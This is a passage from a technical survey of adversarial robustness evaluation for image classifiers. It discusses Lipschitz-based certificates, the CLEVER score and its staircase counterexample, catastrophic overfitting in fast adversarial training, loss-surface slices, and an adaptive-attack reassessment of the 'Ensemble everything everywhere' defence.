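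Underestimating the Lipschitz constant makes the certified radius too large. Suppose the steepest slope in a sample of points is 6, but the true maximum within the ball is 30. The evaluator would announce a radius of 0.5, but the theorem guarantees only 0.1. The image might still be safe out to 0.5, since the steep spot may lie where no attack would pass, but this is unproven. Any sample or search finds slopes that exist, so it gives a lower bound on the constant, and dividing by it gives an upper bound on the radius that the theorem supports.

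A proven upper bound on the Lipschitz constant may make the certified radius too small, but never too large. The simplest bound, used by Szegedy and colleagues, is the product of each layer's largest stretching factor. Weng and colleagues call it very loose. For example, suppose the first layer multiplies one feature by 10 and another by 0.1, and the second layer does the reverse. Each layer can stretch a change by a factor of 10, so the product is 100, but together the layers leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. An image with a margin of 3 would get a certified radius of 0.03 instead of 3.

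Even an exact Lipschitz constant can mislead if it covers the whole input space. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) gives the example of two training points, at 0 and 1, and a classifier that jumps from one label to the other halfway between them. The slope at the jump is infinite, so the classifier has no finite Lipschitz constant, even though the boundary is as far from both points as it can be. A local constant works well here because the slope is zero within any distance less than 0.5 of either point, so the certificate covers that whole distance.

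### CLEVER

Weng and colleagues proposed CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) as a robustness score that needs no attack and works on large networks. For one image and one rival class:

1. Draw 1,024 random points within distance $R=5$ of the image and compute the margin gradient at each.
2. Keep the largest gradient norm.
3. Repeat until there are 500 such maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to them and take its upper end point as the estimate of $L_j$.
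5. Divide the clean margin by this estimate, and cap the result at $R$.

Step 4 is the original part, and it relies on extreme value theory. Under this theory, the suitably rescaled maximum of a large random sample can converge to only three families of distributions, and only the reverse Weibull has a finite upper limit. If the 500 maxima cluster just below 6, the fitted limit will be near 6, even though no sampled point reached it. Statistical tests almost never rejected the fit.

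Weng and colleagues tested the scores on four small CIFAR-10 networks and found that they tracked fairly well with the ℓ2 distances the Carlini-Wagner attack needed to change the networks' predictions.

| CIFAR-10 network | Average distance found by attack | Average CLEVER score |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 0.285 | 0.130 |
| One hidden layer | 0.253 | 0.219 |
| Seven-layer convolutional | 0.195 | 0.072 |
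| The same, with capped activations | 0.159 | 0.045 |

Only the top two networks change places. Weng and colleagues interpreted the higher score for distillation as a sign of real resilience. The attack distances also grew, but the best attack still needed an average ℓ∞ change of only 0.024, or about 6/255, so the improvement would not have protected the network at the usual radius.

The results for individual images are less reassuring. A score is wrong if it exceeds the distance to a known adversarial example. On ImageNet, this happened for at most 4% of images with two of the networks, but for 15 to 25% with Inception-v3 under the Carlini-Wagner ℓ2 attack, depending on the target class. Weng and colleagues note that the gaps were small, but with errors this frequent, the score cannot be treated as a lower bound.

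The sampling may be part of the problem. The paper describes drawing points uniformly from the ball, and in 3,072 dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume lies just beneath its surface. In a ball of radius 5, only about $10^{-141}$ of the volume is within 4.5 of the centre. The half-million gradients per image and rival class therefore describe heavily altered images at a distance of almost 5, whereas the attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded at around 0.2. A good statistical fit to these samples gives no evidence about slopes in regions that the sampling had no realistic chance of reaching.

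### The staircase counterexample

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, attacked the method with a simple construction. Take a vulnerable network and round its input first, using the staircase

$$h(x)=\frac{\lceil cx\rceil}{c}.$$

With $c=255$, this only reduces the input to ordinary 8-bit precision, so the network works about as well as before and is about as easy to fool. But the staircase is flat except at its jumps, and a random point has zero probability of landing exactly on one. Every sampled gradient is therefore zero, so the estimated Lipschitz constant is zero and the score rises to its maximum.

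One could object that CLEVER's theory doesn't cover functions with jumps, because they have no Lipschitz constant. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a narrow, steep ramp, which gives the function a finite but very large constant. A correct certificate would then be close to zero, but sampling still misses the ramps if they are narrow enough. Each of the 512,000 sampled points has 3,072 input values that could fall on a ramp, so sampling is likely to miss every ramp only if the ramps take up no more than about a billionth of each step.

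Numerical rounding can produce the same effect unintentionally. A sigmoid unit (one with an S-shaped response) can saturate until the computer rounds its gradient to exactly zero, and CLEVER gives no warning when this happens. Goodfellow summarized the problem as treating an estimate of a bound as if it were a bound.

Weng and colleagues replied later in 2018 that CLEVER is intended for designers who know how their own network works and can use BPDA to get past the staircase, as an attacker would. They also pointed out that CLEVER uses the logits, which avoids saturation in the softmax, and that random sampling tends to escape small flat regions around an image. To test the reply, they put two masking steps in front of an ImageNet network, one reducing colours to 3 bits per channel and one applying JPEG compression. For the runner-up class, the average score fell from 0.142 without masking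 to 0.102 with colour reduction and 0.115 with JPEG compression, so neither step raised the corrected version's estimate of robustness.

The reply deals only with masking that the evaluator has recognised, a case Goodfellow had already conceded. Reading the logits doesn't fix saturation in hidden layers, and an evaluator who doesn't suspect masking has no reason to apply BPDA.

The same paper adds a second-order score, which uses the slope $b$ at the image and a bound on how fast that slope can change. If $a$ is the largest curvature in the ball and $\gamma$ is the clean margin, the safe ℓ2 radius is $(\sqrt{b^2+2a\gamma}-b)/a$, again capped at $R$. With $\gamma=3$, $b=6$ and $a=4$, this is 0.44, compared with 0.5 for a constant slope. The score requires smooth activations. Weng and colleagues also estimate $a$ by sampling, so it has the same weakness as the original score. On a small CIFAR-10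 network with random target classes, the second-order score averaged 0.036, compared with 0.049 for the original score and 0.264 for the attack distance.

### Smoothness and accuracy on real data

Lipschitz constants also bear on the question of whether robustness must cost accuracy. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how close images of different classes come to each other. On CIFAR-10, the closest pair in the training set is 0.212 apart in ℓ∞ distance, nearly seven times the usual radius of 0.031. When classes are at least $2r$ apart, a perfect classifier exists. Give each class the score

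$$f_i(x)=\frac{\text{distance from } x \text{ to the nearest member of class } i}{r}$$

and predict the class with the lowest score. At a real image, the true class scores 0 and every other class at least 2. Moving the image by $r$ can raise the true class's score by at most 1 and lower a rival's by at most 1, so no rival gets ahead.

This proves that a robust and accurate classifier exists for separated classes, but the formula requires every member of every class, including images nobody has taken. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a family of problems that each have a classifier with 100% robust accuracy. A simple algorithm learns a linear classifier with 100% clean accuracy on each problem, but every learning algorithm averages less than 51% robust accuracy over the family. One non-robust feature reveals the label, while the robust features encode it through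 a rule that cannot be determined from the training data. The separation result also assumes that an altered image keeps its original label, but the labellers in Bartoldson's team thought that some images altered by only 8/255 did not.

To see how smooth real networks are, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues computed an empirical Lipschitz constant:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\frac{\|f(x_i)-f(x_i')\|_1}{\|x_i-x_i'\|_\infty}.$$

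They searched for each maximum with ten gradient steps, much as PGD searches for a high loss. This should find steeper places than random sampling does, though it still gives a lower bound. Their CIFAR-10 results include these, with robust accuracy under ten-step PGD:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Empirical constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.81% | 0.00% | 425.71 |
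| Locally linear regularisation | 91.44% | 22.05% | 94.68 |
| Gradient regularisation | 80.74% | 21.32% | 28.53 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 84.96% | 43.66% | 28.01 |
| Adversarial training | 83.51% | 43.51% | 26.23 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.46% | 48.58% | 13.05 |

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues conclude that smoother models are mostly more robust, but in their table this holds only at the extremes. Gradient regularisation, which penalises large input gradients during training, produced almost the same Lipschitz constant as TRADES with a weight of 1 but half the robust accuracy. On MNIST, a small network trained with TRADES at a weight of 6 had about a third of the Lipschitz constant of an adversarially trained one (2.87 against 8.84) but lower robust accuracy (93.68% against 97.21%). The safe radius depends on the margin as well as the constant, and training that flattens the outputs can shrink both.

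They attribute the remaining loss of accuracy to poor generalisation. The adversarially trained network's robust accuracy was 50 percentage points higher on training images than on test images. Dropout, which switches off random features during training, raised the robust accuracy of the last network in the table to 52.32% and lowered its Lipschitz constant to 8.13. With adversarial training, dropout left robust accuracy at about 43% and raised the constant to 31.59.

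### Detecting attacks by their small margins

The October 2026 paper on Lipschitz-margin detection, mentioned above for its $\sqrt2$, uses the certificate in reverse. Let $M$ be the clean margin, and let $M'$ be the margin by which the network prefers its new label after a successful attack. If margins change by at most $L$ per unit of distance, an attack within $\varepsilon$ can succeed only if $M+M'\le L\varepsilon$, and so

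$$M'\le L\varepsilon-M.$$

A defender sees only the image that arrives, so they don't know $M$. But $M$ cannot be negative for a correctly classified image, so rejecting every input whose margin is at most $L\varepsilon$ catches every successful attack within the radius. With $L = 6$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the cut-off is 1.8. This also rejects clean images with margins at or below the cut-off. If the only available bound on $L$ is 30, the cut-off rises to 9 and the detector rejects most legitimate inputs.

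The paper reports tests of this rule on SortNet, a network built to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The rule caught every attack, as guaranteed. It also rejected 10.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, 31.5% at 0.3 and 58.5% at 0.5. Rejecting every image whose certified radius is too small would have excluded 59.0% of clean images at a radius of 0.3.

Ordinary pretrained networks have no useful proven Lipschitz constant, so the paper estimates one for each input from the change in margin between that input and a nearby point found by a short attack. Two detectors use this estimate to decide which inputs to reject. On a standard CIFAR-10 network (VGG16), the simpler detector caught every attack at a radius of 0.1 but also rejected 29.5% of clean images. At a radius of 0.5, it rejected 92.7% of clean images. In a trial with ℓ∞ perturbations, the other detector rejected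 90.5% of clean images at a radius of 2/255, a quarter of the usual radius.

The paper reports that 76.4% of the successful attacks at a radius of 0.1 were caught and also "formally certified", meaning that the estimated constant was at least as large as the proof requires. Calculating the required constant takes the clean original, which the experimenters have but a deployed detector doesn't, so an operator can't tell whether the guarantee covers a given image. The certified share also depends on the attack. It fell to 9.0% when the attacker aimed for the largest possible wrong-class margin, although the detector still caught everything. Taking the largest of several estimates of the constant raised the share to 98.0%. On ImageNet, the same attacker got 12.6% of successful examples past the simpler detector.

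Making the network smoother helps much more than refining the detector. Adversarial training cut the second detector's rejection rate on clean images from 93.6% to 32.2% at a radius of 0.5.

### Boundary thickness

The certificate concerns the slope around an image, but one can also ask how abruptly the prediction changes where the label flips. Yang, Khanna and colleagues, in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, measure this along a straight line. Take a training image $x_r$ with predicted class $i$, and attack it towards a random other class $j$ to get $x_s$. Then measure how much of the line between them has a probability difference $p_i-p_j$ between two levels, $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

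$$\Theta=\mathbb{E}\Big[\|x_r-x_s\|_2\int_0^1\mathbf 1\{\alpha<p_i(x_t)-p_j(x_t)<\beta\}\,dt\Big],\qquad x_t=t\,x_r+(1-t)\,x_s.$$

The measurement uses $\alpha=0$ and $\beta=0.75$, a twenty-step ℓ2 attack of size 1.0, and 320 images. If the line is 1.0 long and the difference falls from 0.75 to 0 over 0.3 of that length, that image contributes a thickness of 0.3.

Among ResNet-18 networks adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 with different settings, boundary thickness rose with robust accuracy, while the average input margin, estimated along the attack direction, did not separate more robust networks from less robust ones. Thicker boundaries also went with greater resistance to blur, noise and other everyday corruptions. However, thickness is a poor guide to how robust a network is in absolute terms. Training on blends of two images (mixup) gave thicker boundaries than ordinary training, but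 a mixup network still had only 2.0% accuracy under twenty-step PGD at 8/255.

Thickness depends on the scale of the logits. For a linear two-class network, a probability difference of 0.75 corresponds to a logit margin of $\ln7$, or 1.95, so the thickness is 1.95 divided by the margin's slope. A slope of 6 gives a thickness of 0.32. Multiplying the logits by ten reduces the thickness to 0.032 but leaves the boundary and the safe radius unchanged. The measure also relies on an attack to choose the end point of the line along which thickness is measured. If masking stops the attack from reaching another class, the line never crosses the boundary.

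### Gradient alignment and catastrophic overfitting

If the loss gradient is the same everywhere in an ℓ∞ threat set, the single step of FGSM reaches the highest loss in the set and further steps are a waste of time. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, measure how nearly this holds with gradient alignment, the average cosine between the loss gradient at an image and at a random point $x+\eta$ in the surrounding cube:

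$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\big[\cos\big(\nabla_xL(f(x),y),\ \nabla_xL(f(x+\eta),y)\big)\big].$$

The cosine similarity between gradients equals 1 if the gradient always points the same way and is near 0 if the two directions are unrelated. It does not correspond exactly to similarity between FGSM steps, because FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient's components. Gradients of (3, 1) and (1, 3) have a cosine of 0.6 and produce the same FGSM step, whereas (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a higher cosine of 0.8 but produce different steps.

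Alignment matters most in adversarial training with one-step attacks, which is several times faster than training with PGD and prone to a peculiar collapse. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, named it catastrophic overfitting. They trained these CIFAR-10 networks at a radius of 8/255 and tested them with fifty-step PGD and ten restarts:

| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
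|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, with training stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The collapse is sudden. In a run by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% around epoch 23, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, FGSM had been nearly as strong an attack as PGD, with the average loss under PGD never more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM. Gradient alignment dropped sharply at the same time as the collapse. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes the network as learning to mask its gradients from FGSM, which fits the loss peaks that Gomes plotted. According to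 *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), the same thing happens with a one-step version of the DeepFool attack, so the problem is not limited to FGSM.

Wong and colleagues thought random starts helped by making the training attacks more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with PGD but pushing every pixel change to the full 8/255 in one direction or the other, which removes most of the variety. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, against 50.48% for normal PGD training. They argue that random starts help by shortening the average change to the equivalent of about 7/255 per pixel, because a straight-line prediction is more accurate over a shorter distance. Consistent with this, FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start reached 45.35%, against 45.60% with random starts. At a radius of 10/255, however, random starts no longer prevented the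 collapse. Rewarding gradient alignment during training did, and it brought one-step training close to PGD training even at larger radii.

Ordinary validation doesn't catch this failure. Clean accuracy holds up, and accuracy under FGSM improves on test images as well as on training images, so the training curves look better than ever. The following alarms do go off:

- Accuracy under FGSM climbs above clean accuracy, as it did for the FGSM-trained network in Gomes's tests, or rises as the radius grows.
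- A short run of PGD on a few hundred images gives a far lower accuracy than FGSM.
- Some attacked images have a lower loss than the originals.
- Gradient alignment falls towards zero.

Teymourian and colleagues plotted accuracy under FGSM against the radius for a collapsed network that had trained at a fixed 8/255. Accuracy dropped steeply at 2/255 and was high again at 6/255, because the network had adapted to one step length and remained vulnerable to shorter ones. They also propose PertAlign, which compares the gradient at the start of the training attack with the gradient at its end. It takes less compute than gradient alignment because training already computes nearly all of both gradients. In the run that they show in detail, PertAlign and gradient alignment both began to fall around batch 3,775, and accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged around batch 3,825. This short warning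 of about 50 batches gives a program enough time to shorten the step or switch to PGD.

A network can have high alignment without being robust. A two-class linear classifier has an alignment of exactly 1, yet may still misclassify every image after a tiny change. Alignment indicates whether a one-step attack is likely to be adequate, and a low value is a reason to discard FGSM results. Because it is averaged over random points, it can miss a small region where the loss is curved and a stronger attack would succeed.

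### When small gradients accompany a vulnerable network

The gradient of the logit margin helps when a network's confidence has made its loss gradient vanish, but not when the surface is flat at the image and steep nearby, as with Goodfellow's staircase. In that case, measuring the change in the margin over a finite distance works better than taking a derivative. Moving a pixel by one full step of the staircase also changes its rounded value by one full step, so the measured change reflects the slope of the underlying network.

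Even when gradients are small and accurately measured, the decision boundary can be close to the input if the margin is even smaller. A network with a slope of 0.1 and a margin of 0.02 has its boundary about 0.2 away, which is closer than the 0.5 for a network that is sixty times steeper, with a slope of 6, but has a margin of 3. GAIRAT is a real example of a model with small loss gradients and logit margins just above zero.

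## Pictures of the loss surface, the attack path and the feature space

A gradient norm summarizes the loss around an image in one number, which can be small even when the loss is steep nearby. Researchers therefore also plot the loss around an image, the path an attack takes, and the features inside the network. These plots often help explain why an attack performed poorly, but they are much weaker evidence that no adversarial example exists.

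### Drawing a slice of the loss

A loss-surface slice shows the loss on a plane through the image. With $d_1$ and $d_2$ as two directions in pixel space, it plots

$$\ell(a,b)=L\big(f(x+a\,d_1+b\,d_2),\,y\big)$$

for a grid of values of $a$ and $b$. The original image is at the centre, where both are zero. The plane has to run through the space of images, because slices through the space of network weights, which are common in research on training, are little help here. *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness* (2018) found no clear relation between the shape of weight-space slices and robustness, whereas slices over the input differed distinctly between more and less robust networks.

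The first direction is usually the loss gradient or its sign, because gradient attacks start in that direction. *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) pairs the sign of the gradient with the sign of an arbitrary perpendicular direction. For the second direction, *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) uses the signed gradient of another network whose adversarial examples also fooled the network under study. This choice is better informed, because the slice includes a harmful direction even if the network's own gradient is useless.

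The scale of the plot needs care because the plotted square rarely matches the threat set. If both directions consist of signs, a pixel value changes by $a+b$ where its two signs agree. At the corner where $a$ and $b$ are both 8/255, this change is 16/255, twice the usual limit. Only the diamond $|a|+|b|\le8/255$, which has half the area of the square, lies inside the threat set.

Directions of length 1 cause the opposite problem. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a defence based on random filters, plots the loss along two random directions of length 1, from −3/255 to 3/255. The corners of this square are 0.017 from the original image in ℓ2 distance. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it by 1.74, about a hundred times as far, and the difference is greater for larger images. The loss varied by only about 0.00005 across the square. Most networks would look smooth over such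 a short distance, but the paper takes the smooth surface as a sign that the defence does not depend on masked gradients.

A coarse grid can also miss vulnerabilities. Teymourian and colleagues studied a collapsed network that was vulnerable at 2/255 along the FGSM direction but not at 6/255, and that showed the reverse pattern in the opposite direction. A slice with points only at 0 and 8/255 would miss the drop at 2/255, and a slice covering only one side of the image would miss the drop on the other side. A grid of 41 by 41 points between −8/255 and 8/255 has a spacing of 0.4/255, which is fine enough to show both drops.

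If a network makes random choices at prediction time, drawing new ones at each grid point can make the slice rough even when the underlying surface is smooth. That slice shows what a simple attack would encounter. Using one draw at every point shows the surface for that draw, and averaging over many draws shows what an attack that averages would encounter. *DRIFT* averages the same 128 draws at every point, which takes about 215,000 runs of the network on a 41-by-41 grid.

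The shape of the plotted surface also depends on the loss. *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020) plotted the loss surfaces of three networks, first with cross-entropy and then with a loss that combines the margin and the squared change in the probabilities. All three surfaces looked smoother with the combined loss, especially that of an FGSM-trained network with severe gradient masking. For the cat network with its logits multiplied by 100, a slice of the cross-entropy would be flat until an abrupt change at the decision boundary, while a slice of the logit margin would show the slope leading to the boundary.

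### Spiky, flat and smooth slices

A spiky slice is a good reason to distrust high accuracy under a gradient attack, because the attack can get stuck on the many local peaks. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* found such peaks in random slices for networks trained with each of the three logit-pairing methods described earlier. On MNIST, a network trained with logit squeezing had 70.6% accuracy under forty-step PGD from a single start. Accuracy fell to 5.0% when the attack used 200 larger steps and 10,000 restarts. For some images, the attack succeeded only if it happened to start from a favorable point.

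However, spikes do not prove that a network is weak. Adversarial logit pairing could also produce a bumpy surface, yet a network trained with it kept 88.9% accuracy under the same long search. This is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy, but one could not predict from the slice which network would collapse.

Slices can also reveal distortion close to the image. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* examined an ImageNet network trained on one-step attacks and found that the loss was sharply curved near the image and that the gradient there poorly reflected the wider surface. A one-step attack produced a 26.6% error rate. Taking a small random step first raised the rate to 64.8%, higher than the 58.3% from a two-step attack without the random start. The local gradient was therefore a worse guide than a random direction, even though it was larger than in an ordinary network (average norm 0.17,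 compared with 0.10).

Smooth slices are harder to interpret because real robustness often produces them. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) plotted the loss before and after adversarial training. The loss was strongly curved in some directions before training and close to linear afterwards, which helps explain why one-step attacks do almost as well as PGD on adversarially trained networks. Some papers infer properties of the network from a smooth plot. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) treats a flatter slice as a sign of greater robustness, including against unseen attacks, and *Guided Adversarial Attack* says that smooth surfaces verify the absence of masking.

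Four loss plots in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) show why this inference is unsafe. Each shows the loss around one CIFAR-10 image, along PGD's best direction and a random one. PGD had failed to break these four images with 200 steps and 20 restarts, but an attack aimed at several wrong classes had broken them. The surfaces were rather smooth even though all four images had known adversarial examples. The paper calls the smoothness only weak evidence against gradient masking.

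A classifier can have a flat loss surface and resist a gradient-based attack without being robust. Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers by reinforcement learning, which rewards the network when a sampled guess is correct, in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*. On CIFAR-10, the loss slice was flatter than that of an ordinary network, and accuracy under PGD was 55.8%, compared with 5.0% for the ordinary network. But adversarial examples made on the ordinary network reduced the new network's accuracy to 8.3%. Under the gradient-free Square Attack, the two networks had almost the same accuracy, 12.0% and 11.6%.

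The PGD attack used an ℓ2 radius of 7.0, which is equivalent to changing every colour value by about 32/255. An accuracy of 56% at that radius would have been extraordinary without adversarial training, which was another warning that the result might be wrong.

### What a plane can miss

A plane has two dimensions and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, so a random plane almost always leaves out most of the direction that matters. Suppose an image has a logit margin of 3, and the margin falls by 6 per unit of ℓ2 distance along its gradient. An attack that follows the gradient reaches the boundary at a distance of 0.5. The steepest slope within a random plane is typically only

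$$6\sqrt{\frac{2}{3072}}\approx0.15.$$

Over the same distance, the margin in the plane falls only from 3 to about 2.92, so the slice looks flat even though a small adversarial perturbation can change the image's predicted class.

Harmful directions are concentrated in this way in trained networks. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) identified the seven directions to which a network with 784 input values responded most strongly. Removing those seven from adversarial perturbations eliminated about two thirds of the perturbations' effect, while removing seven random directions eliminated almost none.

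In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for the smallest change that altered the label of each of 100 CIFAR-10 images. They then repeatedly looked for the smallest such change perpendicular to those already found, for up to 50 directions per image. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next, and the boundary usually stayed close between the directions too. Adversarial examples therefore occupy a broad region rather than isolated spikes. But 50 directions are only 1.6% of the 3,072 available, so a random plane still mostly misses them.

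The boundary also bent much more sharply within the adversarial directions than within random ones, and the difference between ordinary and adversarially trained networks was smaller in the random directions. Random slices may therefore understate a real difference between two networks.

Using an adversarial direction helps only for images on which some attack has already succeeded. For other images, a researcher has only the directions that failed attacks followed, and these may be the wrong ones.

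### The "Ensemble everything everywhere" case

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) proposed a defence that makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and has many layers of the network vote on the class. The defence combines the votes so that a few extreme ones have less influence. The paper reported 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, close to the best figures on RobustBench.

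Following the defence's gradients from a plain grey image towards a chosen class also produced pictures with recognisable features of that class. Robust networks often behave this way, and the paper presents interpretable attacks as a side effect of robustness.

*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) first plotted slices of the loss surface along two directions, one towards an adversarial example and the other random and perpendicular to it. The original surface was extremely spiky. Fixing the random choices made it much smoother but left a large dip, and averaging over many draws gave a stable overall shape with small spikes. The original attack also found a planted adversarial example in only 60% of cases, below the 95% needed to pass that test.

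The evaluators then designed an attack specifically for this defence. In general terms, it averaged over the randomness, avoided the rule that combined the votes, and searched for longer. They trained the defence from its public code and measured these accuracies at 8/255 on 100 test images:

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Best of the adaptive attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

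With 100 images, a different sample could easily move the 10.9% by three points, but chance cannot explain a fall of 51 points.

The slices correctly indicated that gradient attacks would work poorly, but they showed only part of the cause. The evaluators inferred from the smoother surface that the network itself did not make the gradients unstable. The voting rule also masked gradients, and fixing the randomness does not remove that rule. Avoiding the rule lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 54.0% to 32.6%, and then averaging over the randomness lowered it only to 27.5%. An evaluator who had corrected only for the randomness, the fault visible in the slices, would probably have overestimated the defence's robustness.

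The interpretable gradients were misleading too. Some successful perturbations resembled the new class, but others did not seem to. An earlier defence, ME-Net, also had interpretable perturbations but low robustness.

The first version of this evaluation reported accuracy near zero, but its attack mistakenly exceeded the 8/255 limit. The attack ran in several rounds and measured the limit from the end of the previous round instead of from the original image. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found that changes reached about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 23.6/255 after three, and could reach 160/255 after twenty. The evaluators acknowledged the bug and corrected the attack, and the table above gives the corrected results. They now recommend saving the final images and checking them with a separate program that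 runs the original defence.

Fort, one of the defence's designers, also reported a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 under correctly bounded attacks. That figure is for a stronger version of the defence, so it does not contradict the 13.6%. Fort argues that some successful attacks also change what people see. A lecture audience, choosing from a short list of classes, gave two attacked images the same labels as the network did, calling a house a road and the sea a mountain. These two images were selected, so they do not show how often this happens.

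### Records of the attack path

A path record contains the points an attack visits, whereas a slice may sample points the attack never reaches. The usual statistics for a path are the loss at each step, the cosine between successive gradients, and the number of steps before the first wrong label.

In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule compared these statistics on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. Durgule trained one small convolutional network normally and two adversarially, at ℓ∞ radii of 0.1 and 0.2 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale. For each network, Durgule recorded one twenty-step PGD path, from a random start, for each of 3,000 correctly classified images. The accuracies below come from a separate attack with three restarts.

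| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 0.1 | Accuracy at 0.2 | Gradient cosine at first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | Not stated |
| Trained at 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% | 0.758 |
| Trained at 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% | 0.198 |

The average loss curves of the two adversarially trained networks looked alike, with final values of 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule concludes that loss curves do not reliably distinguish networks of different robustness, and that the number of attack steps before failure is a much better measure. The ordinary network usually failed after the first step. The network trained at 0.1 failed at steps spread throughout the attack, while the network trained at 0.2 withstood all twenty steps on many images.

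The attack radius weakens this conclusion. The published loss curves and failure counts are for attacks at radius 0.1, where the two adversarially trained networks were almost equally robust, so one would expect similar loss curves. The 60-point gap appears only at 0.2, and neither the loss curves nor the accuracy at 0.1 showed any sign of it.

Steps to failure has the same problem. The accuracies imply that about 85% and 89% of correctly classified images survived the three-start attack at 0.1. The largest bars of the two histograms, which count survivors, should therefore differ by only a few points, and most of the separation must be between the ordinary network and the other two. The share of survivors is also a form of robust accuracy, so we would expect it to track robustness.

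In the summary, Durgule describes gradient alignment as similar in the two adversarially trained networks, but the measured cosines differed widely. The network trained at 0.2 had lower alignment and was much more robust at that radius. Zou and colleagues also found low alignment in their reinforcement-learning network (about −0.2 along the path, compared with 0.8 for an ordinary network), but in that case the attack was failing. Low alignment can therefore occur with either real robustness or masking.

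Zou and colleagues explain how it slows an attack. If step $i$ has length $\ell_i$ and direction $u_i$, the distance $R$ from start to finish satisfies

$$R^2=\sum_i\ell_i^2+2\sum_{i<j}\ell_i\ell_j\,u_i^\top u_j.$$

Ten steps of length 1 cover a net distance of 10 if they all point the same way, about 3.2 if they are all perpendicular, and zero if each one reverses the last. If the margin has a Lipschitz constant of $L$, an attack that moves the input a net distance $R$ can lower the margin by at most $LR$. This bound applies only to that run, and another attack might get further. In one experiment, adversarial examples from the ordinary network succeeded where PGD had stalled. The cosine between successive gradients can also be low because the attack is stepping back and forth over a peak, in which case it only means that the attack has stopped making progress.

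The number of steps to failure also depends on the attack. *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) follows one image that PGD could not break in 50 steps. PGD's loss stopped rising at about step 14. A version with momentum and a better choice of step size took almost the same path until then, but it kept raising the loss and broke the image at step 15. The image would have seemed very safe if measured by PGD steps alone.

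The count is also coarse. Training often uses ten-step PGD, so every image that survives gets a score of 10, whether it is secure or would be misclassified at the next step. GAIRAT weights training images by this count. Wang and colleagues' method, MAIL, uses a probability margin instead, but it did little better than GAIRAT under AutoAttack in Kanai and colleagues' comparison.

### Distances and pictures in feature space

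Comparing a network's internal features for clean and attacked images can show how far an attack moves those features. In an early example, *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness* (2019) used a picture of a deer to search for the images with the most similar features. After an attack, networks with adversarial training or adversarial logit pairing retrieved the wrong images, while the paper's method retrieved correct ones.

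Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, made this kind of comparison systematic. They trained 48 small networks on 1,000 MNIST images, three of them normally and 45 on one-step attacks. The attacks were FGSM and two others labelled ℓ2 and ℓ∞, each at five strengths, with three random seeds per setting. For 1,000 test images, they compared the clean and attacked features in the 64-unit layer before the output, using these measures:

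- Normalised displacement is the average distance from a clean point to its attacked version, divided by the median distance between two clean points. If clean points are typically 10 apart and the attack moves them by 2, the displacement is 0.2.
- Neighbour recovery is the share of attacked points that have their own clean version among the ten nearest clean points.
- Maximum mean discrepancy measures the difference between the whole cloud of clean points and the whole cloud of attacked points.

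The main result is that accuracy and displacement can rank the same defences in opposite orders, but this happens only when each network faces the attack it was trained on, and those attacks differ greatly in strength. FGSM changes every pixel by the full radius (apart from clipping). The attack labelled ℓ∞ divides the gradient by its largest entry, so only the pixel with the largest gradient changes by the full radius. For a gradient of (4, 1, −0.4) and a radius of 8 levels, FGSM changes the pixels by (8, 8, −8), while the other attack changes them by (8, 2, −0.8).

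At the greatest strength, a nominal radius of 32/255 for both of these attacks, the results were:

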